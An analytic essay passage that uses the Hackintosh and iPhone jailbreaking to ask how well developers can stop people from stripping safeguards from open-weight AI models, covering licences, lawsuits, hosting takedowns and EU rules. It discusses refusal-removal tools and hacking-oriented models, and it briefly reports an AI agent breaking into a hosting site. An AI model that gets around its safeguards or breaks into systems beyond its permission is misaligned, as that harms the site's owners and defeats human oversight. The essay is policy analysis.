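OpenAI compared its models with a fixed threshold, whereas Moonshot tried not to exceed the capabilities of models already available. Moonshot's standard is easier to defend to customers and investors, because the company gives up little when it can still match its rivals' models. But the limit rises as rivals release more capable models. If DeepSeek releases a model next spring that is better at hacking, Moonshot could release one just as good and still meet its standard.

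Few other developers report enough for anyone to judge their safeguards. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it for harm before release. O'Brien and colleagues found that several major developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they filtered, how much they removed or how they checked the results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't block the development of attacks at all.

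In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published general plans for managing dangerous capabilities, more than twice as many as a year before. When Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could not rule out that their new models would help someone make biological weapons, they added real-time monitoring, controls on how people could use the models, and stronger security. None of these measures helps once a developer has published the weights.

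## Lawsuits, licences and removal from hosting sites

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can act against modified copies mainly by suing, enforcing a licence, or asking hosting sites to delete them. Apple did all three to people who made or promoted Hackintoshes, and the results depended heavily on whom it targeted.

### Apple v. Psystar

Psystar, the Florida company whose argument about leaked keys failed in court, began selling Hackintoshes in April 2008. The first ones cost $399, according to MacRumors' *Psystar Case Comes to a Close as U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review* (2012). Psystar installed Mac OS X on a Mac mini, moved the software to an ordinary computer, and replaced Apple's bootloader and some of its kernel extensions. It then copied this modified version onto the machines it sold. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Apple Inc. v. Psystar Corp* (Schroeder,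 2011), Psystar also shipped an unopened copy of Mac OS X with each computer so that it could say it had bought one.

Apple sued Psystar on 3 July 2008, alleging breach of its licence and infringement of its copyrights and trademarks. It later added a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that introduced the anti-circumvention rules. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Apple on 13 November 2009, finding that Psystar had infringed its exclusive rights to copy Mac OS X, distribute it, and make new works based on it.

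Psystar defended its distribution by arguing that US law lets the owner of a lawful copy resell it without permission. The court replied that this covers only lawfully made copies, and Psystar's computers ran duplicates that Apple had never authorised. Including a disc with each computer didn't make those duplicates lawful, and Psystar hadn't proved that it always included one. Apple's expert examined nine of the computers and reported that three came without a disc and five ran a different version from the one on their disc. Psystar also argued that it had only swapped files and had not altered Apple's code. The court held that replacing whole files while copying the rest still produced a new work based on Apple's.

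The court found that Psystar had violated the anti-circumvention law by using decryption software to make its master copy and by selling computers that contained that software. It found a further violation because a computer copies the operating system into memory whenever it starts, and Apple's encryption also protected the right to make that copy.

On appeal, Psystar mainly argued that Apple was misusing its copyright to control what hardware people used. Courts had accepted similar arguments when a licence shut out rival products. The American Medical Association, for example, had licensed its codes for medical procedures to a government agency on condition that the agency use no others. Apple's licence had no such condition, and Psystar was free to write its own operating system, so both courts rejected the argument. Schroeder also held that people who bought Apple's disc were licensees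 and did not own the software, because Apple had called the transaction a licence and put significant limits on use and transfer.

Apple and Psystar settled the remaining claims, and Psystar agreed to pay $1,337,550 in damages and $1,337,500 in legal costs. In its December injunction, the US District Court for the Northern District of California doubted that Psystar could pay, because it had lost money in 2008 and 2009 and had already filed for bankruptcy. The court gave Psystar until the end of the month to comply. News outlets were already reporting that it had stopped selling computers with the Mac system installed, about 17 months after Apple sued. Psystar lost its appeal in September 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 14 May 2012 (Bishop, 2012, *High Court Nixes Psystar Appeal In Apple OS X Copyright Row*).

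The injunction covered future versions of Mac OS X as well as those in the lawsuit. None of Apple's technical countermeasures had stayed effective across versions. But an injunction binds only the defendant and people working with it, so Apple would have needed a new lawsuit to stop anyone else.

Psystar had turned to selling a program that apparently let customers install Snow Leopard on PCs themselves. The district court did not decide whether the program was legal, but refused to exempt it from the injunction and warned that Psystar would be selling it "at its peril". Eric Goldman's blog (2011) raised the possibility that Psystar might have done better by supplying an unaltered copy of the system and the extra software separately. Many hobbyists were doing roughly that by then, using Apple's own disc and a bootloader from a forum.

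Hobbyists weren't clearly safe either. The district court had accepted that Psystar's customers infringed Apple's copyright each time they started their computers, because doing so put an unauthorised copy into memory. The same reasoning might apply to hobbyists, but Psystar hadn't contested the point, so the court heard no arguments against it.

### Apple's complaints about hobbyists

Apple was gentler with hobbyists. On 16 February 2006, two days after the first patch for 10.4.4 became public, it sent the OSx86 Project a DMCA notice. Apple was complaining about links, according to the notice's archived title in *Apple Invokes DMCA to Stifle OS X Discussion* (sesomedia, 2006). Softpedia's *The OSx86 Project Lives* reports that the links led to the website of the programmer who had been getting Mac OS X to run on PCs. The project closed its forum, spoke to Apple's lawyer, removed a few links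 and was back online within about two days. A second hobbyist site went offline completely, according to e-ChannelNews. The programmer had patched 10.4.5 by the end of the month.

In January 2009 Apple complained about a Wired video that showed how to install Mac OS X on a small laptop. The writer announced on Twitter that Apple was suing, but Gizmodo's *The Netbook Hackintosh Video Apple Made Wired Take Down* explains that this was a misunderstanding. Wired removed the video after reviewing the complaint. OSNews reported that Wired left the accompanying article up while it considered removing that too.

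The evidence that the law stopped commercial sellers comes largely from Psystar, which was losing money and might have failed even if Apple hadn't sued it. Apple doesn't seem to have sued any individual hobbyist, but the law still affected how hobbyists worked. Forums removed links, one programmer left Apple's key out of his kernel, and Elliott tested his bootloader on a real Mac to comply with the licence. These precautions inconvenienced people but didn't stop them from making Hackintoshes.

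Apple also had practical reasons to treat the two groups differently. Psystar had an address, a product line and customers who rang Apple for help when their computers went wrong. Suing a pseudonymous programmer who gave software away would have recovered little money and caused a lot of bad publicity, and somebody else might have taken over the work.

### What a model's licence can do

Meta's terms for Llama 3.3 forbid users to remove its safety measures intentionally, and Google's terms for Gemma 3 forbid attempts to get around safety filters. Google also reserves the right to restrict use of the model remotely, but it cannot do so on a computer that is offline. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 models use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not prohibit removing a model's refusals. Anyone may alter the weights and repost them if they keep the required notices.

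Meta's restrictive licence did not stop people from modifying Llama. 10a Labs traced 57% of the repositories it identified to Western models and 38% to Chinese ones. Llama accounted for 52% of the Western group and Gemma for 17%, while Qwen accounted for 80% of the Chinese group. Llama and Qwen were therefore each the source of roughly 30% of the total, and Gemma of about 10%. The licence may still have deterred some people, because Llama was extremely popular and might have been modified even more under looser terms.

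Licences that forbid modification may also matter less than they did. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to Qwen being widely available.

A developer with restrictive licence terms could use much of Apple's argument against Psystar. A modified model usually keeps most of the original's content and changes some of it, as Psystar's master copy did. But nobody disputed Apple's copyright in Mac OS X, while it is uncertain whether anyone owns a copyright in a model's weights, because US copyright protects human authorship and a training algorithm chooses the weights. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, and a person who downloads a repackaged copy from a third party may never have agreed to it.

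A developer that wanted to sue would also struggle to find a suitable defendant, because most people who remove safeguards publish one model under a pseudonym. The closest equivalent to Psystar is a company that commissioned a modified model from a well-known producer and now sells access to it. The company charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its "uncensored" models. But the commissioned model is based on Mistral Small, which the French company Mistral released under Apache 2.0. That licence allows modification, so the company selling access probably infringed nothing by having the model modified.

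### Why anti-circumvention law fits badly

The DMCA's ban on circumvention applies to measures that control access to a copyrighted work. Apple's encryption was such a measure, because nobody could run the Finder without the keys. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy, inspect and run the weights without a key from the developer, and refusal training prevents none of this.

The statute protects copyrighted works, and facts about poisons don't belong to Meta or Google, which weakens any argument that refusals control access to the knowledge inside the model. Refusals also have no equivalent of Apple's keys, an authorised way to make the model answer for approved users. The ease of removing refusals wouldn't by itself defeat a developer's claim, because the court in Psystar's case protected Apple's lock even though the key was on the internet.

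If this is right, the law's ban on trafficking in circumvention tools probably doesn't cover the program that automates the removal of refusals either. That ban was one of the most useful provisions for Apple, because it covered supplying tools as well as using them. Developers could probably bring their models under the law's protection by encrypting the weights, as in the schemes Casper and colleagues describe, but they would have to give up open release.

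### How the companies replied in May 2026

The Financial Times and Alice tested modified versions of Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, both of which came with restrictive terms. Alice did not tell Meta or Google what it had found before going to the newspaper. In the version of the article published by The Irish Times, neither company mentions enforcing those terms.

Google called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses its open models before release and withholds any that it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. Both accounts describe what a developer does before it publishes the weights. This focus may be realistic because the legal tools are weak, but it does not address the models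 already in circulation.

GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the removal program, said it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because the code has educational value and helps security researchers. Under that rule the program can stay, since it removes refusals and doesn't attack anything.

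### What hosting sites remove

Hosts can act quickly on a copyright complaint. US law generally protects a host from liability for its users' infringements if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice. Schroeder describes how Timothy Vernor bought a used copy of some design software at a garage sale and listed it on eBay. The software's maker sent eBay several notices, and eBay eventually suspended Vernor's account before any court had ruled. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 has no copyright complaint against someone who modifies it and follows the licence, so removal of the modified copy depends on the host's own rules.

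Hugging Face, the main hosting site for AI models, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that a model without safeguards doesn't necessarily fit that description. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

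In early October the hosting company took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same account still offered another modified GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Other accounts still offered models for offensive hacking. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working ransomware and software that records what people type. The company didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

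A rule based on what a model is designed for is easier to defend than a ban on all modified models, which would also cover those made for fiction and security research. But hosts mostly rely on a model's label to learn its purpose. Removing the words "offensive cyber" from a model's name doesn't change its abilities, but it makes it much harder to show that the model breaks the rule. Specialists disagree about what the policy should be. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how refusals work, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn".

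### One account with 936 models

The site's largest known removal of modified models involves the redistributor that had published 936 of them. 10a Labs finished collecting data in early March 2026 and later found that the account's profile and models had disappeared. It describes them as "removed" but doesn't say whether the site or the account's owner removed them, or why, so this may not be a case of enforcement.

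10a Labs says that the 936 models "continue to persist as downstream copies", but doesn't report searching for such copies. Many of the models probably survive in some form, because the account had repackaged other people's models, and deleting its versions would have left the originals untouched. Even if nobody replaced the 936, the average across the collection would fall only from 2.4 repackaged copies per original to about 2.1.

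The case also doesn't test the study's main argument, which is about losing a producer's originals. Here the site lost a redistributor, which shows at most that a large source of compressed copies can disappear at once.

### Laws on people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies and individuals that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the training process. Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

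Removing refusals uses nowhere near that much. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, which is harder than removing refusals, they used about 300 million tokens. The original training had used 550 billion. For the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the share was

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

A third is about 600 times that amount, and editing the weights directly takes even less computing power. Under this test, almost everyone who publishes modified models is therefore exempt from the duties of a provider, however dangerous the result. The Commission presumably set the threshold high to spare small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights, but that responsibility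 again falls on the original developer. The Act may also apply to a business that builds a product around a modified model.

No law passed in 2026 seems to specifically target modified models. The debate in Washington that summer was about restricting open-weight models altogether. It intensified after a break-in at the main hosting site, which gave both sides arguments. According to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*, an AI agent from OpenAI carried out the break-in, and a Chinese open-weight model helped contain it after leading American models had failed. Safety guardrails had complicated the defenders' work.

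### Whether a few hosts could make a difference

The argument for acting through hosts is that much depends on a few of them. If the registry that many applications rely on stopped offering modified models, for example, programmers would lose the easiest way to install one, and convenience seems to have mattered more to them than supply. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the results to everyone.

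However, copies can move to other sites, and many models are already on more than one platform. On one peer-to-peer mirror, users share the files among themselves without a central server, so there is no single company to which a developer or a court could complain. The mirror advertises links to models that "can never be taken down", but a file stays available only as long as someone keeps sharing it. Popular models would probably last, while obscure ones could disappear without anybody deleting them.

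Hosts also can't do much to stop people from replacing a deleted model, since anyone with the original weights and the program that removes the safeguards can make a similar one. A host would have to delete the original too, and few would delete a model that businesses use every day.

Hosting sites could reduce fraud and harassment by removing models stripped of their safeguards, if many offenders are opportunists. Removal would be a poor defence against a small group planning a serious attack, because the group needs only one copy. Whether it is worth the loss to novelists and security researchers therefore depends on which users are the main concern.

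## Dependence on new releases, and the end and return of the Hackintosh

Apple came closest to ending the Hackintosh in September 2026, when it released macOS 27, the first version since the move to Intel that does not run on Intel processors. Existing Hackintoshes kept working, but no bootloader or patch could upgrade them to it. By the end of November, three projects had shown macOS 27 running on computers that Apple didn't make, although none was ready for everyday use.

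How much a change like this hurts depends on what a modified copy still needs from the vendor. A Hackintosh needs a lot from Apple, while a modified AI model needs almost nothing from its developer.

### What a Hackintosh still needs

A Hackintosh that its owner never updates will start and run its old programs for as long as the hardware lasts, but it gradually becomes less useful. The Eclectic Light Company's *What's the future for your Intel Mac?*, a guide for owners of Apple's own Intel machines, explains that only the current version of macOS gets every security fix. The two versions before it get some fixes, often late. Apple updates Safari only on these three versions, and large software companies such as Microsoft normally support only versions that Apple still supports. Going online with a version of macOS therefore becomes a bad idea after about three years.

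New hardware needs new drivers, and on a Mac most drivers come with macOS. If a Hackintosh's graphics card broke, the replacement might work only with a later version of macOS, or with no version at all.

Apple also runs services such as iMessage and iCloud on its own servers, where it can refuse a particular computer, much as the developer of a closed model can suspend an account. Hackintosh owners often had trouble signing in to iMessage, but Apple doesn't seem to have used its servers to block them as a group.

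A hobbyist who wanted a useful computer thus had to keep installing new releases from Apple, whose restrictions the computer was built to avoid. An old copy was easy to keep but didn't stay useful for long, so the OSx86 community put its effort into each new version.

### Support shrank before it ended

Hackintoshes had been losing Apple's drivers for years. Newer Nvidia graphics cards stopped working with Mojave in 2018. In 2023, Sonoma dropped the drivers for Wi-Fi cards from older Macs. Many hobbyists had bought those cards because macOS supported them. Hobbyists found a way to restore the old drivers, but they had to alter Apple's system files, as in the early days, and repeat the job after updates.

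New features increasingly required Apple's own Arm chips. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features introduced in 2024, never ran on Intel Macs. The Eclectic Light Company says Sequoia and Tahoe, the 2024 and 2025 versions of macOS, brought Intel owners some new features, but much of what Apple emphasised needed an Arm chip.

By Tahoe, the only Intel Macs Apple supported were the last Intel iMacs, the 2019 Mac Pro and a few late MacBook Pros. Hobbyists still got it running on PCs. In November 2025 AppleInsider found them installing both the first release and later minor updates, though they often complained of problems with sound, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. It concluded that Apple had done little to lock them out. Apple had little need to, since it had already announced that the next version would not support Intel.

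### Apple leaves Intel

Apple announced on 22 June 2020 that it would move the Mac to processors of its own design, and it began selling the first of these Macs that November. The chips use the Arm architecture, so an Intel processor can't execute programs built for them. For the next five years Apple built every version of macOS for both architectures, because it still had Intel customers to support. It sold its last Intel model, the Mac Pro, until 2023.

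In June 2025 Apple said that macOS 26 Tahoe would be the last version for Intel Macs. (Apple went from macOS 15 to 26 so that the number would match the coming year.) AppleInsider explained that OpenCore, the bootloader most hobbyists then used, could not get around this because the next macOS would contain no Intel kernel for it to start and no Intel versions of Apple's programs.

The earlier breakages were different because nearly all of an update's code still ran on a PC. When an update needed a timer or processor feature that the PC lacked, hobbyists only had to repair the code that didn't run.

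AppleInsider offered only one "vaguely plausible workaround", emulating an Apple processor on a PC at reduced speed. Hobbyists on Reddit were mostly resigned, and some said they would enjoy the support while it lasted. They already had Tahoe running on PCs, barely a week after Apple released the first test version. By November, AppleInsider thought it unlikely that anyone would get macOS 27 to work.

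Apple probably wasn't targeting Hackintoshes when it dropped Intel support. It said it wanted to put all its effort into its own chips, and the decision also cut off customers who had bought expensive Intel Macs. Even so, it worked against Hackintoshes more thoroughly than any measure Apple had aimed at hobbyists.

A PC running Tahoe is not obsolete yet. The Eclectic Light Company expects Apple to issue the last security fixes for Tahoe in 2028, and major software companies to stop making Intel versions of their programs around then.

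### Snapintosh

The first of the new projects ran macOS on a PC with an Arm processor. In October 2026 an engineer, Miguel Cruz, posted videos of macOS 27 running on an Asus Zenbook A16, a Windows laptop with a Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite processor. Cruz named the project Snapintosh. The laptop booted to the Mac desktop, opened programs and drew the screen with its own graphics chip.

*Процессоры Intel, AMD и Snapdragon вместо Mac* (Antipov, 2026) explains that macOS requires not only a processor with the same architecture as Apple's chips but also a particular arrangement of memory, controllers and security features. Snapintosh supplies these through a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system and controls what hardware it can detect. When macOS checks for a part that only a Mac has, the hypervisor imitates it. The developers also had to write a driver for Qualcomm's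 graphics chip, since Apple had never needed one.

The keyboard, touchpad and internal drive work. Sound, the camera, Bluetooth, sleep and external monitors do not, and Wi-Fi has worked only in a test that passed the connection through a Mac. Cruz described the system as "usable but not yet smooth", according to Windows Central's *The man who put macOS on a Snapdragon X2 Elite*. Antipov says the software writes directly to the internal drive, so a mistake could destroy the owner's copy of Windows.

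Snapintosh also needs a second computer, a Mac running macOS 27, to start the laptop, so for now it can't save anyone the price of a Mac. Monitor's *Vrnitev Hackintoshev* (2026) adds that the laptop has to be plugged into the mains. WinFuture's *Nach iOS-Jailbreak-Comeback* (2026) suggests that cheaper laptops with related Qualcomm chips might eventually make Hackintoshes attractive again, but the project supports only the top chip in the range. AppleInsider's *One particular Windows ARM laptop can be made into a Hackintosh* (2026) points out that even other laptops with that chip would take work to support.

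### Stela

Stela is more ambitious, because it runs macOS 27 on ordinary PCs with Intel or AMD processors. Its developer, Tyler Smith, released the first version on 11 November 2026. Seventeen months earlier, AppleInsider had considered this kind of emulation only vaguely plausible.

Stela starts from a USB stick before any operating system and presents the PC to macOS as a Mac mini with Apple's M2 chip. It then translates each Arm instruction into one or more x86 instructions that do the same thing. It translates some of the code in advance and stores the result to save time later. It has to translate the rest as the system runs, because a program can load or generate code that wasn't available beforehand. すまほん!!'s *普通のPCでmacOS 27が起動？* (2026) reports that the first version handled more than 3,000 forms of Arm instruction.

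Translation slows software down even when it works perfectly. One Arm instruction may need several x86 instructions. An Arm processor also has about twice as many general registers as an x86 processor, and these small stores hold the numbers it is working on. The translator must therefore keep some of those numbers in memory, which is slower to reach.

Smith leaves Apple's system image unmodified, as later Hackintosh bootloaders did. This probably has the same advantage it had for them, for as long as Apple supports real M2 Mac minis. But Apple's current chips contain security hardware that holds secrets unique to each machine. If Apple made macOS depend on those secrets, the protection would be much harder for Stela to bypass than the one from 2006, which used the same keys on every Mac.

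Hobbyists never managed to write a replacement for the Nvidia drivers missing from Mojave, but Smith has written a graphics driver for Nvidia cards. Stela works only with those cards, from the GTX 16 series to the RTX 50 series. Programs on a Mac send drawing commands through Metal, Apple's graphics system. Smith's driver converts the small programs that run on the graphics card into a form used by Mesa, an open-source graphics library common on Linux. Reusing Mesa presumably saved a great deal of work.

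Stela was unreliable when it appeared. Smith warned that it was unlikely to start at all on a given computer, and Tom's Hardware's *macOS on PC becomes possible again thanks to Apple Silicon translator* quotes a description of it as "slow and not very stable". People widely shared a screenshot of macOS 27.2 on a fast AMD machine, and one outside programmer sent in a fix after completing installation and the first start. Others with supposedly suitable PCs reported freezes. HardverFokusz.hu's *Stela* (2026) reports that many users joined the project's chat server to post photographs of macOS almost starting. AppleInsider's *Hackintosh may be lurching back to life with Stela* (2026) says that macOS and most applications do start, but very slowly.

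Smith released three versions in half a day and had reached version 0.4.1 by 14 November. Wi-Fi and sound still didn't work. Monitor lists Bluetooth as working, HardverFokusz.hu describes it as limited and Antipov says it is unsupported, perhaps because each looked at a different version. As of 15 November, Antipov knew of no independent test showing that either Stela or Snapintosh could run macOS reliably every day on a wide range of PCs.

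Neither project distributes Apple's software. Stela downloads macOS during installation, and Smith leaves it to users to comply with Apple's licence. Both projects therefore avoid the copying and resale for which Psystar lost in court, though they may still face other legal risks.

### XNULinux

Later in November, the programmer Heyang Zhou published XNULinux, which runs macOS 27 inside Linux. Apple publishes the source code of its kernel, XNU, and Zhou built that code as a module, software that Linux can load into its own kernel. A second module gives Apple's kernel access to memory, processor time and the network. The two systems share one processor, and Mac programs run beside Linux ones. This design would hardly be possible without the kernel's source code, which hobbyists in 2006 had spent months waiting for Apple to publish.

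Finder, Safari and networking work in XNULinux, but it runs only on Arm computers. According to *XNULinux runs macOS natively on ARM Linux* (Sneddon, 2026), preparing it requires access to a Mac, Apple's programming tools and a lot of patience. Zhou also had to weaken some of macOS's security features and calls this a "stopgap". Sneddon doubts that XNULinux will ever become usable enough to revive the Hackintosh scene.

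Accounts differ on which computers can run it. Linuxiac's *XNU Linux Offers a New Way to Run macOS Applications on Linux* (2026) says it needs a Mac with an Apple chip, on which Linux runs in a virtual machine. That setup would not be a Hackintosh. Sneddon treats the Mac as only one option. This account is more convincing because Zhou published screenshots of macOS 27 on a DGX Spark, a small Arm computer that Nvidia sells for AI work.

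| Project | First shown | Computer | Method | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapintosh | October 2026 | one Asus laptop with an Arm processor | a hypervisor imitates Mac hardware | needs a Mac to start; no sound, camera or sleep |
| Stela | 11 November 2026 | Intel and AMD PCs with recent Nvidia cards | translates Arm code and imitates an M2 Mac mini | slow and unstable; no Wi-Fi or sound |
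| XNULinux | late November 2026 | some Arm computers running Linux | loads Apple's kernel into Linux | needs a Mac to prepare; weakened security |

### Two months or six years

The lag after the release of macOS 27 in September was short. Cruz was showing Snapintosh by 20 October, 20 to 49 days after the release, depending on the exact release date. Stela followed 42 to 71 days after the release. Apple's protection for the first Intel Macs had lasted 35 days.

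But Apple had been shipping an Arm version of macOS since November 2020, and nobody seems to have got it to a usable desktop on a PC before October 2026. Measured from that first release, the lag was almost six years, which would be the longest in the history of the Hackintosh, apart from breakages that hobbyists never fixed.

Which figure is fairer depends on why nobody did it sooner. Hobbyists had little need for a slow emulator of the Arm version while Apple was still releasing an Intel one, which had nearly all the same features, ran at full speed and worked on a PC within days. The timing supports this explanation, since two projects by different people appeared within weeks of the first version without Intel code.

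However, the work was also hard, and some of the necessary hardware was missing. Fast Arm laptops from companies other than Apple were rare until about 2024, and Snapintosh depends on a newer chip than those laptops used. I suspect that lack of need explains most of the delay before 2025, and that difficulty explains more of it afterwards, when everyone knew that Intel support was ending.

Even the shorter lag makes the hobbyists' progress look better than it is. In February 2006 a patched copy of 10.4.4 ran at close to full speed on a suitable PC, and many people could have used it for work. None of the 2026 projects can replace an everyday computer. The community has shown that it can run a new release again, but the practical choice for most former Hackintosh owners is still to stay on Tahoe, buy a Mac or use something else.

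### Whether AI tools helped

AI coding tools improved greatly in the same period, which could also explain why these projects appeared together, but there is little direct evidence of this. Sneddon describes the XNULinux documentation as written by a language model, but people often use AI to document code they wrote themselves. Cruz mentioned "de-slopifying the codebase" of Snapintosh. "Slop" is slang for careless AI output, so the remark suggests that a model wrote some of the code, though programmers also use the word for any messy code. No similar evidence has emerged for Stela. Its three releases in half a day might reflect AI help, or just the small corrections that usually follow a first release.

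Ho's *I Came, I Prompted, I Left Part 2* describes a related project that shows what may now be possible. Two programmers wrote a graphics driver for Apple's M4 chip in about a month, when such a driver normally takes years. The title implies that they gave much of the work to an AI model. The driver is for running Linux on a Mac, the reverse of a Hackintosh, but the work is similar. They had to learn how undocumented hardware behaves by recording what passed between it and Apple's software, then write code that behaved the same way.

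If AI tools did help, they may have removed one of the old limits on the hobby. During the Intel years, the whole community had to wait for the few people who could alter a kernel. AI might let those people work faster or let others attempt the same work. The hobby would still depend on Apple for every new version of macOS.

### How a model file ages

A modified model has few of these needs. Most programs that run models are open source, so if a new version stops reading an old file format, people can keep using the previous version. A new graphics card only has to do the same arithmetic. The weights don't need security fixes, though the program that runs them may.

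The model does go out of date. Its training text covers nothing that happened after the developer collected it, although a user can supply recent documents in the prompt. Newer models also make fewer mistakes and can manage longer tasks. Many users will switch for those reasons alone.

People who remove safeguards from AI models don't have to do it soon after release. Llama 3.3 was 17 months old when the Financial Times removed its safeguards in May 2026, and it still gave answers that the newspaper thought alarming enough to report. A version of macOS that old would already have been missing some security fixes.

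Whether age makes a modified model less dangerous depends on what someone uses it for. The lethal dose of a poison doesn't change, so a correct answer from a 2024 model will still be correct in 2030. A model used for hacking should lose targets as software companies fix known flaws and defenders, who can use better models, search for new ones. This should happen slowly, because many organisations put off updating their software for years. Fraud falls somewhere in between, because an old model will still write convincing scam emails, but banks and email providers may get better at catching them.

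The owner of an old Hackintosh has to put up with an outdated computer, which is a reason to give up and buy a Mac. But someone who wants to use an AI model for harm needs only one that is good enough for that purpose, and may not care that better ones exist.

### When a developer stops publishing weights

The closest an AI developer can come to Apple's move is to stop publishing weights. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without publishing its weights. Alibaba says the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The company had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing other Qwen models, so this was not a complete change of policy. If it stopped publishing those other models as well, hobbyists would get no new versions of one of the two model families they modify most.

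Withholding the weights protects the new model better than Apple's change of processor protects macOS. Apple has to put macOS on its customers' computers, so anyone can get the code and try to translate it. Nobody outside Alibaba can modify Qwen4-Max without stealing its weights. People could train another model on its answers, but the result is usually weaker.

Withholding new releases doesn't affect the Qwen models that people already have, which Alibaba can't recall. Alibaba can't withdraw its permission to use them either, because the Apache 2.0 licence on Qwen 3 is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. Apple's decision also left existing copies of Tahoe alone, but Tahoe, unlike Qwen 3, has a cutoff date. It will stop receiving security fixes in about two years, and its owners will be worse off without them.

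So the effect of withholding builds up slowly, as the old models fall further behind. It starts from the present gap between open-weight and closed models, which Bengio and colleagues put at less than a year. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December and came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one test of coding agents. That comparison understates the gap, because Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, and the leading American companies also have more capable unreleased models.

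If every developer stopped publishing weights at once, the gap would grow roughly like this:

gap after *t* months = present gap + *t*

With a hypothetical current gap of six months, the best open-weight model would be 30 months behind after two years. The formula applies only if closed models keep improving and nobody improves the old open ones. The second condition is too pessimistic about what hobbyists can do with further training and better software. The formula also measures only how far the old models trail new ones. They would still have the abilities they had when the last weights came out, so any dangerous help they could give then would still be available.

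One AI company's decision to withhold weights has a much smaller effect than Apple's decision to drop Intel. Apple is the only source of macOS, so every Hackintosh owner lost the next version. Alibaba has competitors that still publish weights. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, shortly before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights.

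## Whether the argument from the Mac to AI models holds

The difference between one supplier and many is one part of a longer argument from the Mac to AI models:

1. From 2005 to 2025, Apple's updates delayed Hackintosh users but did not stop them.
2. Apple hurt them far more when it stopped releasing versions for Intel processors.
3. Open-weight models share the features that let Hackintosh users recover from updates. Users hold the whole product, run it on their own machines, and can all use one person's solution.
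4. Open-weight models lack most of the dependence on the vendor that made the end of Intel releases so damaging.

If all four premises are true, people should be able to keep removing safeguards from released models at least as well as hobbyists kept up with new versions of macOS.

Even then the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because models might come with an obstacle that Hackintosh users never faced, most likely data filtering. The premises can also be disputed.

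### Apple's restraint, and the choice of a survivor

The first premise may reflect Apple's attitude more than the hobbyists' abilities. Apple barely defended its lock after 2006, and a vendor that cared more might have stopped the hobbyists.

Apple's restraint matters less for AI models than it seems to, because an AI developer can't resist modification at all after release. Apple was also trying to prevent modification in January 2006, and its protection lasted five weeks. But a developer can still try harder before release, so if someone invents training that withstands modification, Apple's restraint will become a serious weakness in the argument.

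The Hackintosh is also a suspect example. People still write about it because it lasted, whereas a hobby that Apple had stopped within a month would have left little record. If a case is chosen because it survived, its survival isn't evidence that such practices usually survive. Apple's restrictions on the iPhone in the same years are a useful comparison, and hobbyists did much worse against them.

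### How iPhone jailbreaking declined

Jailbreaking an iPhone means exploiting flaws in its operating system, iOS, so that it will run software Apple hasn't approved. Vice's 2017 history, *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, describes how easy this once was. One of the first sets of instructions, from 2007, had 74 steps, but by October of that year iPhone owners could jailbreak their phones by visiting a website. In 2011 Jay Freeman, who ran an alternative app store for jailbroken phones, said it had 4.5 million weekly users.

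When Vice's article appeared, the current version of iOS had no public jailbreak, and the newest version that had one was from July 2016. *tachy0n* (Siguza, 2025), a jailbreak developer's account, describes a later public jailbreak, released on 23 May 2020, that used an unfixed flaw in the latest iOS. Apple fixed the flaw nine days later. Such releases had been common a decade earlier, but according to Siguza there were no others in the next five years.

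The lag for iOS 26 was much longer than almost any in the Hackintosh's history. The first public jailbreak took nearly eleven months, according to TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch*. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026) lists only the iPhone 11 range and the second-generation iPhone SE as compatible, and only on the earliest releases of iOS 26. Public jailbreaks for the iPhone 12 to 15 stopped at iOS 17.3.1, and there were none for the iPhone 16 and 17.

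The public hobby of jailbreaking iPhones declined much further than the ability to do it, since some people could still jailbreak them in private. In December 2016 a 19-year-old Italian hacker jailbroke a Vice reporter's new iPhone 7, but he had no plans to release the method, which may have been worth up to $1 million.

### Why it declined, and whether models are similar

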